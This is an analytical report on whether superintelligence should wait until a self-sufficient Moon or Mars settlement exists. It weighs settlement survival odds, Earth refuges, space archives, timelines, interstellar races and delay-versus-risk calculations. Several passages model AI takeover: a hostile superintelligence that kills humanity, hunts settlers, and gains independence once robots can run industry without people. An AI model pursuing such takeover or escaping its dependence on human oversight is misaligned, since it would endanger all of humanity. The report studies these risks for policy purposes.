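For a pandemic with *a* = 0.1, if a settlement has an 80% chance of failing without supplies, *c* is 0.82. If the settlement could live without Earth, *c* would be 0.1. A commenter on Sandberg's post notes that no colony in Antarctica supports itself economically, let alone produces everything it needs, even though Antarctica has breathable air. Until a settlement on Mars is self-sufficient, *c* is high for every kind of catastrophe, even those confined to Earth.

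The table gives rough values for a settlement that no longer needs supplies.

| Catastrophe on Earth | c | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that AI speeds up | 0.1 to 0.3 | The war need not spread, but a settlement that belongs to one side is a target |
| Engineered disease | 0.05 to 0.2 | The voyage works as a quarantine unless the disease stays hidden or somebody sends it on purpose |
| AI that kills people, then breaks down | 0.1 to 0.4 | The AI may fail before it can reach Mars, but may already have sent software |
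| Superintelligence that keeps going | 0.8 to 0.99 | It has time, industry and probably a motive |
| The same hostile AI in control on both worlds | Close to 1 | It has nothing to cross |

A superintelligence could spare people using only a tiny fraction of its resources. This makes a catastrophe on Earth less likely but does little to reduce c, which covers only the cases in which the AI has already ended intelligent life on Earth. An AI that was slightly fond of people, or found them too harmless to bother with, would probably not have done that. An AI that did either had a reason to kill people or had no interest in avoiding it. If the reason was that people might interfere, it applies more strongly to settlers who could build a rival superintelligence.

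The best argument for a lower figure is that an AI might kill people by accident. A machine that covered Earth with factories until the planet overheated might ignore Mars for decades, giving the settlers time to scatter among the asteroids or leave the solar system. Another commenter thinks people become really safer only once they live around other stars. Even then, a superintelligence could probably build faster ships than theirs, though it would have to know where they had gone.

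If a quarter of the extinction risk from AI comes from war and disease, with c at 0.2, and the rest comes from superintelligence, with c at 0.9, the overall c is about 0.73. But a delay postpones only superintelligence, so the right value for judging the benefit of having a settlement before it arrives is 0.9. With a transition risk of 10%, the settlement would lower the chance of losing everything by one percentage point. Unless the delay also made superintelligence safer, it would be worthwhile only if its downsides were small.

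This problem is easy to miss because the definition of secure expansion requires d to be close to zero but sets no limit on a. Humanity could wait a century, meet the definition, and still have a settlement that a superintelligence could destroy. Supporters of the delay proposal would need to add a condition about defence, and it isn't clear that anyone could meet it.

### Refuges on Earth

Refuges on Earth are an obvious alternative for the disasters that settlements do protect against. Sandberg thinks they would cost little compared with settling Mars, although people dispute how well they would work. He sees three natural advantages in Mars: the voyage acts as a quarantine, the signal delay limits the spread of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. He thinks a Moon habitat would have nearly the same advantages, and that asteroid settlements would be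 dispersed and mobile.

The Moon is only about three days away, so people would have to enforce a quarantine there. A lunar habitat could keep new arrivals in a separate building for six months, but so could a refuge on an island. The distance to Mars makes isolation hard to waive when somebody important wants to come in, which is some advantage, but settling Mars is an expensive way to get it.

The philosopher Ian Stoner prefers protective measures on Earth to a Mars colony. In *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb (2019) quotes him as arguing that a colony insures against only a narrow range of threats, because settlers would carry war and environmental destruction with them. Stoner also finds it hard to imagine an asteroid killing every human. Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars too. He adds that a measure on Earth, such as asteroid detection,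 tends to address one kind of threat, while a colony's distance protects it against several, including pandemics.

Gottlieb is right that a refuge doesn't have to be immune to human failings, as long as it fails at a different time. But a stocked bunker also protects against several threats at once, and he dismisses refuges quickly, mainly by citing the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doubts. He grants that a full case for colonising Mars would require comparing its costs and benefits with those of other measures, such as cutting nuclear stockpiles. He also accepts that Mars might be the best place for a colony and still be a poor hedge.

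As a commenter under Sandberg's post points out, no plausible disaster would leave Earth less hospitable than Mars. Survivors in a bunker could eventually come out to air, water and soil, while survivors on Mars would have to keep complicated machinery running for as long as they lived there. Someone replying under the same post suggests that sealed habitats developed for space would also make excellent refuges on Earth, so the two projects could help each other.

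It makes sense to build refuges on Earth first to protect against nuclear war and disease. They would be ready sooner, and many small ones would be harder to wipe out than one large one. Space settlements would add protection against a disaster that reached every bunker or one that nobody has thought of. Sandberg sees this broad protection as a reason to build refuges of any kind, but he is unsure whether space is the best use of the money.

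A bunker would offer very little protection against a superintelligence. If it controlled the planet, it could take its time searching for refuges, and their builders would probably have left records of their locations. Mars would be somewhat safer, because an attacker would have to make a deliberate effort to get there. But neither a bunker nor a Mars settlement would offer enough protection to justify postponing superintelligence until one is ready.

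### Archives on the Moon and Mars

Musk's proposed stores of knowledge would preserve records instead of people. He described them to the journalist Liel Leibovitz in Tablet's series *God Coded*. The episode came out on 1 December 2026, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere construir una “biblioteca” fuera de la Tierra*. Musk wanted the stores to hold as much of Earth's knowledge as possible, perhaps all of it, with copies in deep space as well. He feared that people would lose skills again, as Europeans lost the ability to build great aqueducts after Rome fell. Clubic points out that Rome's fall didn't end all innovation, though western Europe did lose some technical skills.

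The reports disagree about how the archives would work. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) describes text laser-engraved on stone or another tough material to last thousands of years without electricity. Clubic says that Musk gave no details about storage. Infobae and Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge* both say that he named no date or budget.

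La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk imagine une stratégie pour préserver le savoir de l’humanité* (2026) lists precedents for the idea. In October 2018 the Arch Mission Foundation and the company SpaceChain put a copy of the English Wikipedia into low Earth orbit. In 2019 the foundation sent a library of about 30 million pages to the Moon on the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed. Musk's own Tesla, which SpaceX launched in 2018, carries Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy on a glass disc.

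An archive would be much cheaper than a settlement. Clubic quotes an engineer's estimate of more than $900,000 to send a tonne of equipment into space. Even at a hundred times that price, sending a tonne of engraved plates to the Moon would cost about $90 million.

The archive would be hard to get back. Suppose a war leaves a few thousand people who can no longer make steel. Instructions for making it would help them enormously, but they could not reach instructions stored on the Moon. By the time their descendants could travel there, they would have rediscovered most of what they needed. In Asimov's story, people live on the distant planet where the knowledge is kept and can bring it back. Musk's archive would work the same way only if there were also a settlement whose people could read it, use it and return to Earth. Otherwise, engraved plates in caves and libraries on several continents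 would do more good for less money.

| Option | What it preserves | After a war or engineered disease | Against a lasting hostile superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuges on Earth | Small groups of people | Survivors can resettle Earth on foot | Very little, since all are within reach |
| Habitat on the Moon | People, if it needs no supplies | Survivors need a working spacecraft to return | Very little, since signals arrive in just over a second |
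| Settlement on Mars | People, if it needs no supplies | The same, with a six-month voyage | Some extra time if the AI isn't already there |
| Scattered asteroid settlements | People, if they need no supplies | The same, with several groups who could return | More time, since the AI has to find them all |
| Archives in space | Records only | Of use once somebody can fetch them | None |
| Archives on Earth | Records only | Of use to any survivors who can find and read them | None |

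Musk named a rogue superintelligence that destroys "all, or almost all" of us as one of the dangers the archives are meant for. If it destroyed almost all of us and then stopped working, the archives might help the survivors rebuild, though they would have to decide whether to keep the records on building AI. If it destroyed all of us, no humans would be left to use the archives, and the superintelligence would probably already know most of what they contain.

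## What secure expansion would take, and the dangers it brings

Nobody has come close to building a settlement that can survive without Earth, and everyone who has lived in space has relied on supplies from Earth. Supporters of delaying superintelligence have to explain how anyone would know that a settlement no longer needed those supplies, and roughly when that might happen. They also have to answer people who think spreading through space would make humanity less safe.

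### When a settlement counts as secure

Nobody can observe whether a settlement would last "indefinitely", as the definition of secure expansion requires, so a rule for ending the delay would need conditions that inspectors could check. A reasonable set is:

- Enough people live there to avoid inbreeding and to fill every trade that keeps them alive.
- They produce their own air, water and food, with enough to spare for an accident or a failed harvest.
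- They can build new power plants as well as run the old ones.
- They can make every essential spare part, and the machines that make the parts.
- Children born there grow up healthy and have healthy children of their own.
- The settlement has gone years without deliveries, and its essential stocks have not shrunk.

The population a settlement needs depends on how much the settlers have to make for themselves. Vermeer's team thought a few thousand survivors could repopulate Earth, but they would have air, soil and the remains of cities. A few thousand people on Mars might avoid inbreeding and still be far too few to run mines, hospitals and a chip factory. Musk's goal of a million people is closer to the workforce an industrial society needs, though it is not a measured minimum.

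Food production gives a rough idea of how long secure expansion would take. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites an estimate from work by Cannon and Britt that it would take at least 100 years to build a Martian colony that can feed a million people. Gottlieb treats growing enough food as a minimal test, since a colony that could feed itself might still lack medicines or replacement pumps.

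Settlers would also need to replace the equipment that supplies their air and energy. A device on NASA's Perseverance rover has made small amounts of oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Mars's thin atmosphere. Making enough for a city would take a lot of power, and sunlight on Mars is less than half as strong as on Earth. Settlers could bring solar panels or reactors, but these wear out, and a settlement that couldn't replace them would eventually run out of power and oxygen.

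Spare parts may be the hardest condition to judge from outside. Suppose each of a million settlers needs a tonne of manufactured goods a year, and local factories make 99% of that by weight. The settlement would look almost independent, yet it would still import 10,000 tonnes a year. If those imports included the chips that control the air supply and shipments stopped, everyone would die some time after the last chip failed. Inspectors would therefore have to find out which goods a settlement can't make, since they could judge little from the percentage it can.

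No amount of money would much speed up learning whether people can have and raise healthy children beyond Earth. Gravity is about 17% of Earth's on the Moon and 38% on Mars. Only twelve people have walked on the Moon, none for more than about three days, and nobody has been pregnant or grown up there. If the first child on Mars were born in 2040, that child might become a parent in about 2065. Animal experiments could reveal problems sooner. If low gravity harmed children, settlers might have to live in rotating habitats that imitate Earth's gravity, which would be a much bigger building project.

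A settlement could rehearse being cut off from Earth while help was still available. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, so a Mars settlement that refused one round of deliveries would go more than four years without any. Surviving that long would prove little if the settlers had started with ten years of spare parts, which is why the last condition mentions stocks.

### The Moon, Mars and the stars

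Musk now favours the Moon over Mars as the first place to build a city, according to TRT World's *SpaceX prioritises 'self-growing city' on the Moon in less than 10 years*. He reasons that SpaceX can launch to the Moon every ten days, so its engineers can learn from mistakes much faster.

| | Moon | Mars | Proxima Centauri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | 2 days | 6 months | 420 years at 1% of the speed of light |
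| Chances to launch | Every 10 days | Every 26 months | Any time |
| One-way signal | Just over a second | 4 to 20 minutes | 4.2 years |
| Local air | None, though the rock contains oxygen | Thin carbon dioxide | Unknown |
| Sunlight | Strong, but most places have nights of two weeks | Weaker than on Earth, with dust storms | None for most of the journey |

Musk's argument holds for building a base quickly, but the residents of an easily supplied base have little reason to make it independent. A lunar city might have tens of thousands of residents and still import its nitrogen and carbon, which are scarce in lunar soil. Mars has more of what people need, and the long gap between deliveries would force settlers to make things for themselves. The first large settlement is therefore likely to be on the Moon, but Mars is a better candidate for the first secure one.

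Settlements around other stars can't come first, because a ship that takes centuries to arrive has to support its passengers without resupply and so must meet almost every condition on the list before it leaves. If only interstellar settlement would make humanity safe from AI, superintelligence would have to be delayed far longer than it would for a settlement on Mars.

### Where spaceflight stands in late 2026

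Most plans for large settlements rely on SpaceX's Starship, a rocket designed to have both of its stages reused. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that Starship made its first successful orbital flight only in September 2026. On the 15th test flight, on 13 and 14 November, the upper stage orbited Earth 14 times and returned to Texas, where mechanical arms on the launch tower caught it for the first time. SpaceX lost the booster in the Gulf of Mexico after a low-fuel alarm. It had caught three boosters on earlier flights, but has never recovered both stages from the same flight.

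Malcolm Macdonald, president of the Royal Aeronautical Society, thinks full reuse could fundamentally change the economics of reaching space. Catching Starship's upper stage once doesn't establish that SpaceX can routinely inspect, repair and relaunch it. Starship also has to refuel in orbit before it can travel further, and SpaceX had not yet demonstrated this as of mid-November, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026). Universe Today's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* reports that NASA hopes to land astronauts on the Moon with Starship as early as 2028, after a test in Earth orbit in 2027.

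Musk's dates have moved a lot. He once planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*, he said in February 2026 that the first flights would leave in "about 5 to 7 years", and that building a city would take less than ten years on the Moon and more than twenty on Mars. By July, according to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *马斯克绘太空蓝图* (2026), he aimed to send the first cargo to both places by the end of the year and people to Mars within five years.

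Musk also hopes to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He admitted that this figure was rather outrageous when only a dozen or so people have ever been there (Folk, 2026, *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). TRT World recalls that in 2017 he expected SpaceX to fly private citizens around the Moon the following year, which didn't happen. His dates are a better guide to what SpaceX wants than to what it will do.

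In *The Mars Delusion*, a sceptical essay in the magazine Noema, Wismayer (2026) calls Musk's advocacy "zany" but credits him with cutting costs. Launching a kilogram cost over $54,000 on the space shuttle and now costs about $1,500 with SpaceX. In 2024 Musk predicted that people would land on Mars in less than ten years, with perhaps a city in twenty and "for sure in 30, civilization secured". Wismayer finds this timetable suspiciously close to Musk's likely lifespan. NASA and reportedly China have aimed to send people to Mars in 2033, but a return expedition would fall far short of a settlement that can survive without Earth.

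As a rough calculation, suppose a million Mars settlers need ten tonnes of equipment each, or ten million tonnes in all. Lifting it into Earth orbit would cost $15 trillion at $1,500 a kilogram, or $100 billion at the $10 a kilogram that Gottlieb gives as the target for Starship. Getting it from there to Mars would cost extra. If each ship carried 100 tonnes, the settlement would need 100,000 landings. A century has about 46 launch windows to Mars, so about 2,200 ships would have to leave in each one, not counting the flights that refuel them. Finishing in twenty years would take about 11,000 ships per window. SpaceX's Falcon 9, a much smaller rocket, made 165 orbital launches in all of 2025.

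Ten tonnes each is only a guess, and local industry could greatly reduce the load. But cheap launches alone will not produce a secure settlement soon, because the number of ships and the growth of local industry matter as much as the price.

### How long the delay would have to be

The delay would last from when developers could build superintelligence until expansion becomes secure. For superintelligence, the table uses an early date of 2030, from the scenario *AI 2040*, and a later date of 2050, based on Garrett's "few decades".

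| When expansion counts as secure | Date | Delay from 2030 | Delay from 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk finishes a self-sufficient Moon city in ten years | 2036 | 6 years | None |
| Musk's 2024 timetable for Mars holds | 2054 | 24 years | 4 years |
| People born on Mars have healthy children | 2065 | 35 years | 15 years |
| Mars can feed a million people after a century of building | 2131 | 101 years | 81 years |
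| Settlement takes two centuries, within Garrett's "possibly centuries" | 2226 | 196 years | 176 years |

The third row covers only one of the six conditions, so it is a minimum. The fourth assumes that building starts in 2031, the early end of Musk's February estimate.

The first row implies a delay of only six years. *AI 2040* recommends a ten-year postponement for other reasons, so if Musk were right, waiting for settlement would not lengthen that postponement. But that row depends on a company that has never landed anything on the Moon building a city there within a decade, and on the city needing nothing from Earth. The better-supported rows imply delays longer than most people's working lives, and in some cases longer than any country has kept to a single policy on a new technology.

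Uncertainty about when settlement will happen affects the length of the delay more than uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive. Moving superintelligence from 2030 to 2050 shortens the delay by at most twenty years, while the estimates for settlement differ by almost two centuries. The two dates are also linked, because slower AI progress would give engineers less help with settlement, so the slow column probably belongs with the later rows.

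### Whether settlement needs the AI that a delay would forbid

If settlement needs AI, as Garrett expects, a ban that went too far would delay settlement and therefore last longer. In the worst case, settlement would be impossible without superintelligence, and the delay would become the permanent halt to progress that Bostrom counted as an existential disaster.

SpaceX's plans already rely heavily on AI. Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*, reports that Musk intends to send robots ahead to prepare the infrastructure. "The robots build the settlement before the humans show up," said Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team. He explained that the robots would draw on shared computing from satellites instead of each carrying a very capable AI system. SpaceX has applied to launch 100,000 of these satellites.

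How much a ban would slow this down depends on what takes the time. Let S be the number of years that settlement would take without advanced AI. Let f be the share of those years spent on work that AI could speed up, and k the number of times faster that the permitted AI makes this work. Settlement then takes

S × (1 − f + f/k) years.

Suppose S is 100 and f is 0.7. If the permitted AI made that 70% of the work ten times faster, settlement would take 37 years. A superintelligence that did the same work instantly would still need the other 30 years, so the ban would delay settlement by only seven years. If the permitted AI only doubled the speed, settlement would take 65 years and the ban would delay it by 35.

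The physical limits that Garrett blames for the slow pace of spaceflight suggest that AI could not speed up a large share of the work. It cannot make the planets line up more often, and finding out how children develop on Mars would mean waiting for them to grow up there. A superintelligence might get round some of these limits, for instance by designing much faster ships, but it would still have to build and test them.

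Narrower AI could probably do much of the rest. It could search for better materials, design habitats, monitor air systems for faults and control robots that dig and build. None of these tasks obviously requires superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence that allowed such systems might therefore postpone settlement by years rather than centuries.

However, a city in which robots do most of the work needs AI that is competent at almost every trade. Such AI might not be superintelligent, but developers could find that making it so takes little further work. Robots that could build a working city from Martian rock could also keep power stations and chip factories running on Earth without people. That would end AI's dependence on people for power and spare parts, which is a safeguard today. A long delay could therefore end with superintelligence arriving after this safeguard is gone.

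Settlers could avoid this by relying on human labour, but they would then need more people, more ships and more time. Supporters of the delay would have to choose between a faster settlement that makes machines independent and a slower one that makes the delay harder to maintain.

### Conflict within the solar system

Some critics think humanity should not hurry to leave Earth. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, concludes that the probability of human annihilation could rise in a colonised universe. In a companion paper from the same year, Torres goes further and writes of colonisation that "the longer the delay, the better" (quoted in Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018). Someone who accepted this and also wanted AI to wait for colonisation would be postponing both indefinitely.

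Torres builds on the 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common authority live in constant fear of attack. Settlers on different worlds would develop different cultures, religions and politics, and eventually become different species. Because they would have little in common and no shared government, Torres expects lasting insecurity and wars that cause immense suffering. Gottlieb writes that others, including the political scientist Daniel Deudney, also warn that colonisation would be catastrophic, and links Deudney's concern to the same problem of keeping order among scattered settlements.

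Milan Ćirković, in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres treats very different kinds of expansion as if they were the same. Within the solar system, messages take minutes or hours, which Ćirković considers trivial. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Some of the consequences Torres predicts might follow, but only from the much longer delays across the whole Galaxy or beyond. Ćirković thinks it naive to expect that a colony on Mars is more likely than life on Earth to lead to new species and deadly conflict.

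Some historical evidence supports treating Mars separately. Gottlieb cites Kohler's study of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can hold territory if a message can reach it within about three months and an army within about six. Mars is within both limits, while Proxima Centauri is far outside them.

But launch windows, which Gottlieb mentions as a complication, could put Mars outside the second limit. An army that had just missed a launch window would wait up to 26 months and then travel for six, so Earth might take 32 months to respond to a revolt. Earth could send orders to Mars but would struggle to enforce them, at least until it had faster ships. Settlers who no longer needed supplies from Earth would be freest to ignore those orders, and the delay proposal requires settlers who are self-sufficient in this way.

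As Gottlieb says, independence need not lead to war, and much would depend on how the settlers achieved it. But a war could be very destructive, because the technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. A rocky asteroid 300 metres across that hit at 20 kilometres per second would release about as much energy as 1,700 megatons of TNT. That wouldn't end humanity, but it could devastate a country, and the threat alone might start an arms race. Diverting an asteroid would probably take years, which would give astronomers a chance to notice.

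Settlers might also fear their own rulers. Gottlieb expects strict policing in early settlements, because one careless or hostile person could kill everyone in a sealed habitat. A government that controls the air supply has a power over its citizens that no government on Earth has. If such a government ran the only surviving settlement after a disaster on Earth, its values could shape everything that came later.

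Ćirković thinks staying on Earth would be worse. He argues that future technology will produce very different kinds of people there too, within easy reach of one another, and that a government could prevent this only through repressive control over everyone. He is right that staying on Earth doesn't guarantee peace, but people could also settle space later. He gives the chance of an asteroid causing extinction as about one in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century. Natural disasters are therefore little reason to hurry, and the case for early settlement has to rest on dangers that people create.

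### Races between the stars

Against Torres's view of conflict over interstellar distances, Ćirković argues mainly that war comes from drives natural selection gave us, and that beings who had moved beyond biology would leave those drives behind. But he also argues in the same paper that an AI bent on making spaceships would defeat one bent on making paperclips and so leave more descendants, which is natural selection acting on machines. Hobbes's argument also doesn't require aggressive people, because those who merely fear an attack may strike first.

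Ćirković's argument from logistics is better. An attacker who crosses light-years arrives with few supplies and faces a defender who has a whole planetary system to draw on. The defender could also destroy whatever the attacker came to take. An invader who wanted resources would do better to go to one of the Galaxy's billions of undefended stars. This leaves wars of religion or ideology, which he thinks people would wage by transmitting ideas instead of sending fleets.

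He also dismisses Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, more than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if their entire mass were converted to energy. Even with that much energy, the process would take tens of millions of years, so the victims would have time to prepare. Torres could concede this point and still worry about smaller weapons, but the most extreme danger looks unlikely on present physics.

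If conquest is so difficult, whoever reaches a star first may keep it forever. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, models such a race between two groups with mature technology. He assumes that nobody can profitably seize what another group has claimed, because the owners could burn up their resources first. Each group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest as fuel. With perfect engines, the probes reach a speed of

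v = c × √(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. The group with more resources can build the same number of probes from a smaller fraction, so its probes go faster. Suppose one group has 80 units of resources, the other has 20, and each builds 10 units of probes. For the first group f is 1/8 and the speed is 99% of light speed. For the second f is 1/2 and the speed is 87%. Over 1,000 light-years the richer group arrives about 150 years earlier, and it does so everywhere.

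The poorer group could send fewer, faster probes to a handful of targets, launch in secret, or collect resources nearby before going further. In Sandberg's example of the last option, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival would take 361 years flying straight, but can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. This works only if the gathering takes between about 7 and 40 years and the richer group doesn't claim those resources itself.

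A race for the stars would therefore begin in the solar system. Whoever controlled most of its industry when interstellar probes became practical could claim most of the resources beyond it, and latecomers in Sandberg's model have no way to seize them. His assumption about seizure doesn't hold for the early solar system, where a mining company couldn't burn up its asteroid to keep it from a rival. Claims there would depend on law and force, and people could revise them much more easily than claims around other stars.

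Ćirković points out that settling the solar system is a precondition for almost every later kind of expansion. A Mars city built to protect humanity would therefore help make possible the interstellar conflicts that Torres fears, though it would not itself cause them. The delay proposal might also start the race early. If governments agreed that superintelligence must wait for settlement, each would have a reason to settle quickly, both to end the wait and to get ahead of its rivals.

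Sandberg warns that people lose the ability to enforce agreements over large distances, so they need good ground rules before settlers lose touch with one another. He thinks most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could waste all but one part in 10^30. A treaty on who may claim other stars would therefore have to come before the first launch. If Garrett is right that small probes could leave for Proxima Centauri this century, that launch may come before anyone can finish a secure settlement on Mars.

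## What delay costs the long-term future

Waiting a century or two for a secure settlement would also postpone whatever humanity might do in the rest of the universe. How much that matters depends on whose lives count. On the impersonal view, all possible future lives count, including those of people who will exist only if we make certain choices. The people who would die during the wait count too, but possible future people outnumber them so heavily that these deaths hardly affect the result.

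### Astronomical waste

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many possible lives are lost while humanity delays settling space. He assumed the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of one star might run computers that perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10^17 of them. One star could then support 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. If each mind lived for a hundred years, every century of delay would mean about 10^38 fewer lives.

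Bostrom's lower estimate counts only biological humans, so it doesn't depend on whether a simulation can be a person. If ten billion people could live around an average star, our local supercluster could hold 10^23 of them, and every second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom called this loss astronomical waste. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the loss seems to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. Delay would lose only the beginning of the very long future that extinction would eliminate. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

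To see where that figure comes from, let D be the number of years for which humanity could use these resources if it started now, T the delay, and P the chance that humanity survives to use them. Suppose that every year of use is worth the same, and that the stars burn out on the same date whether or not anyone uses them, so that the delay removes T years from the start. Raising P by one percentage point then exactly makes up for the delay when

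(P + 0.01) × (D − T) = P × D,

which gives T = 0.01 × D / (P + 0.01).

If survival is already almost certain, raising its probability by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about a hundredth of the time the future would otherwise last. Galaxies last for billions of years, and a future of a billion years or more gives Bostrom's figure of more than 10 million years. If the chance of survival without the delay is 50%, the acceptable delay is nearly twice as long.

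The acceptable delay shrinks in proportion to D, the length of the future humanity can expect. If that future were a million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth about 10,000 years of delay. If it were 10,000 years, the same reduction would be worth about a century. Delaying long enough to settle space could therefore be worthwhile even if the future is much shorter than Bostrom assumed. But this result depends on valuing distant years as much as near ones. Someone who values each year 0.01% less than the year before loses about 1% of the future's value by waiting a century, which cancels the gain from the lower risk.

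Suppose the transition to superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a hostile superintelligence would have a 90% chance of also destroying a settlement beyond Earth. Having the settlement first would then lower the chance of losing everything from 10% to 9%. By Bostrom's comparison, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, so waiting a century would be easily justified. But the comparison leaves out the danger humanity faces while it waits. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting ten million.

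Leaving out background risk can greatly change an estimate of cost-effectiveness. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad considers a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1% of its original level. One published estimate put the cost at $0.13 to $5 per year of life saved. When Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to $50 to $200, because many of the people saved from disease would lose their future to something else.

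### When to stop waiting

Bostrom also meant to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal view, but *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves this to future work that "might never get done". The paper does credit Binder (2021) with a simple rule for balancing background risk against transition risk.

Let h be the background risk per year, and a(t) the chance that a superintelligence launched in year t turns out well. Assume that a good one ends the background risk and a bad one ends humanity. The chance that a launch in year t leads to a good future is then

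W(t) = exp(−ht) × a(t),

where exp(−ht), or e to the power −ht, is the chance that humanity is still there to launch it. Waiting slightly longer changes W at the rate

W′(t) = exp(−ht) × (a′(t) − h × a(t)).

This is positive as long as a′(t)/a(t) is greater than h. So humanity should wait while the annual percentage growth in the chance of success is greater than the annual background risk, and launch when the two are equal.

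If the transition risk falls at a steady rate k per year, the rule is to launch once that risk has fallen to h/(h + k). The table shows the results for h = 0.1%.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Transition risk at launch | Wait if it starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 23 years | 39 years |
| 1% | 9% | 10 years | 170 years |
| 0.1% | 50% | None | None |

With the slowest progress, waiting isn't worthwhile even when the transition risk is 50%, because each year of delay adds more background risk than it removes from the launch. The acceptable risk also depends on who is deciding. A government that thinks it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at a transition risk of about 9%, even if safety was improving by 10% a year and humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12%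 to 8% could therefore do harm by leading that government to launch years too early.

The steady rates in the table are a simplification. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that safety will improve fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to matter, because researchers can then test the system itself. In its model, progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, moderate for several more years and very slow after that. If so, the last ninety years of a century-long pause would add little safety. A ban on building the system at all would add less than the full pause, because researchers would never reach the fast stage. These phases are only assumptions, though. Somebody could also steal the system or launch it early while researchers study it.

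### The break-even point for a settlement

Unlike safety research, a settlement improves the odds all at once, when it becomes able to survive without supplies from Earth. For decades before that, it offers no protection against an AI catastrophe. Binder's rule doesn't account for this jump. Following the rule in the first year, when the chance of success isn't growing, would mean launching superintelligence immediately, even if a large improvement lay ahead.

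The answer is to compare the two dates directly. If people launch superintelligence now, the chance of a good outcome is 1 − p, where p is the transition risk. If they wait T years for a secure settlement, it is

exp(−hT) × (1 − pc),

where c is the chance that a catastrophe on Earth also destroys the settlement. Waiting is better if the second figure is higher, which requires

c < [1 − (1 − p) × exp(hT)] / p.

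The table gives the value that c must stay below. The thresholds are this report's own calculations from illustrative inputs, not estimates from the literature. If developers could otherwise build superintelligence in 2030, a wait of 24 years corresponds to Musk's 2024 timetable for Mars, and a wait of 196 years corresponds to two centuries of settlement.

| Length of wait | p = 10%, h = 0.1% | p = 10%, h = 0.01% | p = 50%, h = 0.1% |
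|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 100 years | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 196 years | No value is low enough | 0.82 | 0.78 |

In the first column, waiting a century makes sense only if the settlement is almost certain to survive. The background risk over that century is about 9.5%, which offsets nearly all the benefit of removing a 10% transition risk. Even a settlement that no AI could harm would not justify waiting more than about 105 years.

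If c is about 0.9, which seems reasonable for a superintelligence that keeps going after killing everyone on Earth, waiting a century lowers the chance of a good outcome in the first column from 90% to 82%. It makes almost no difference in the other two columns, raising the chance by about a tenth of a percentage point in one and lowering it by about a quarter of a point in the other. A much shorter wait would do better, but it requires Musk's timetable to hold.

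The result therefore depends heavily on h, which nobody has measured. The figure of 0.1% comes from the economist Nicholas Stern. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) calls it "oft-cited" and uses it in a simulation. The paper also cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, so almost all of the 0.1% has to come from things people do. We can't tell from history whether the true figure is ten times lower. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and the chance of surviving that long is 92% if the risk is 0.1% a year and 99% if it is 0.01%.

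### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission is safety research during the delay. If the transition risk after the wait is q instead of p, the chance of a good outcome after waiting is exp(−hT) × (1 − qc). For a century's wait with p at 10%, h at 0.1% and c at 0.9, waiting improves the chance of a good outcome only if research brings q below about 0.6%. Without settlement, the threshold is about 0.5%. Nearly all the reduction in risk would have to come from research, and settlement would add very little.

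If research can make superintelligence that safe, there is also no reason to wait the full century. Suppose the transition risk starts at 10% and falls by 10% a year. Launching after 23 years, the delay given by Binder's rule, has about a 97% chance of a good outcome. Waiting a hundred years lowers that chance to about 90%, no better than launching at once, because the 77 extra years add more background risk than they remove in transition risk. On the impersonal view, there can therefore be a case for delaying a few decades for safety and against waiting until a settlement is ready.

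Correcting some of the other omissions would strengthen the case for waiting. A secure settlement would protect people against nuclear war and engineered disease as well as AI, so the background risk should fall once it exists. The calculation doesn't include this reduction before the launch. If the settlement became secure halfway through a longer delay, the second half would be less dangerous than the first.

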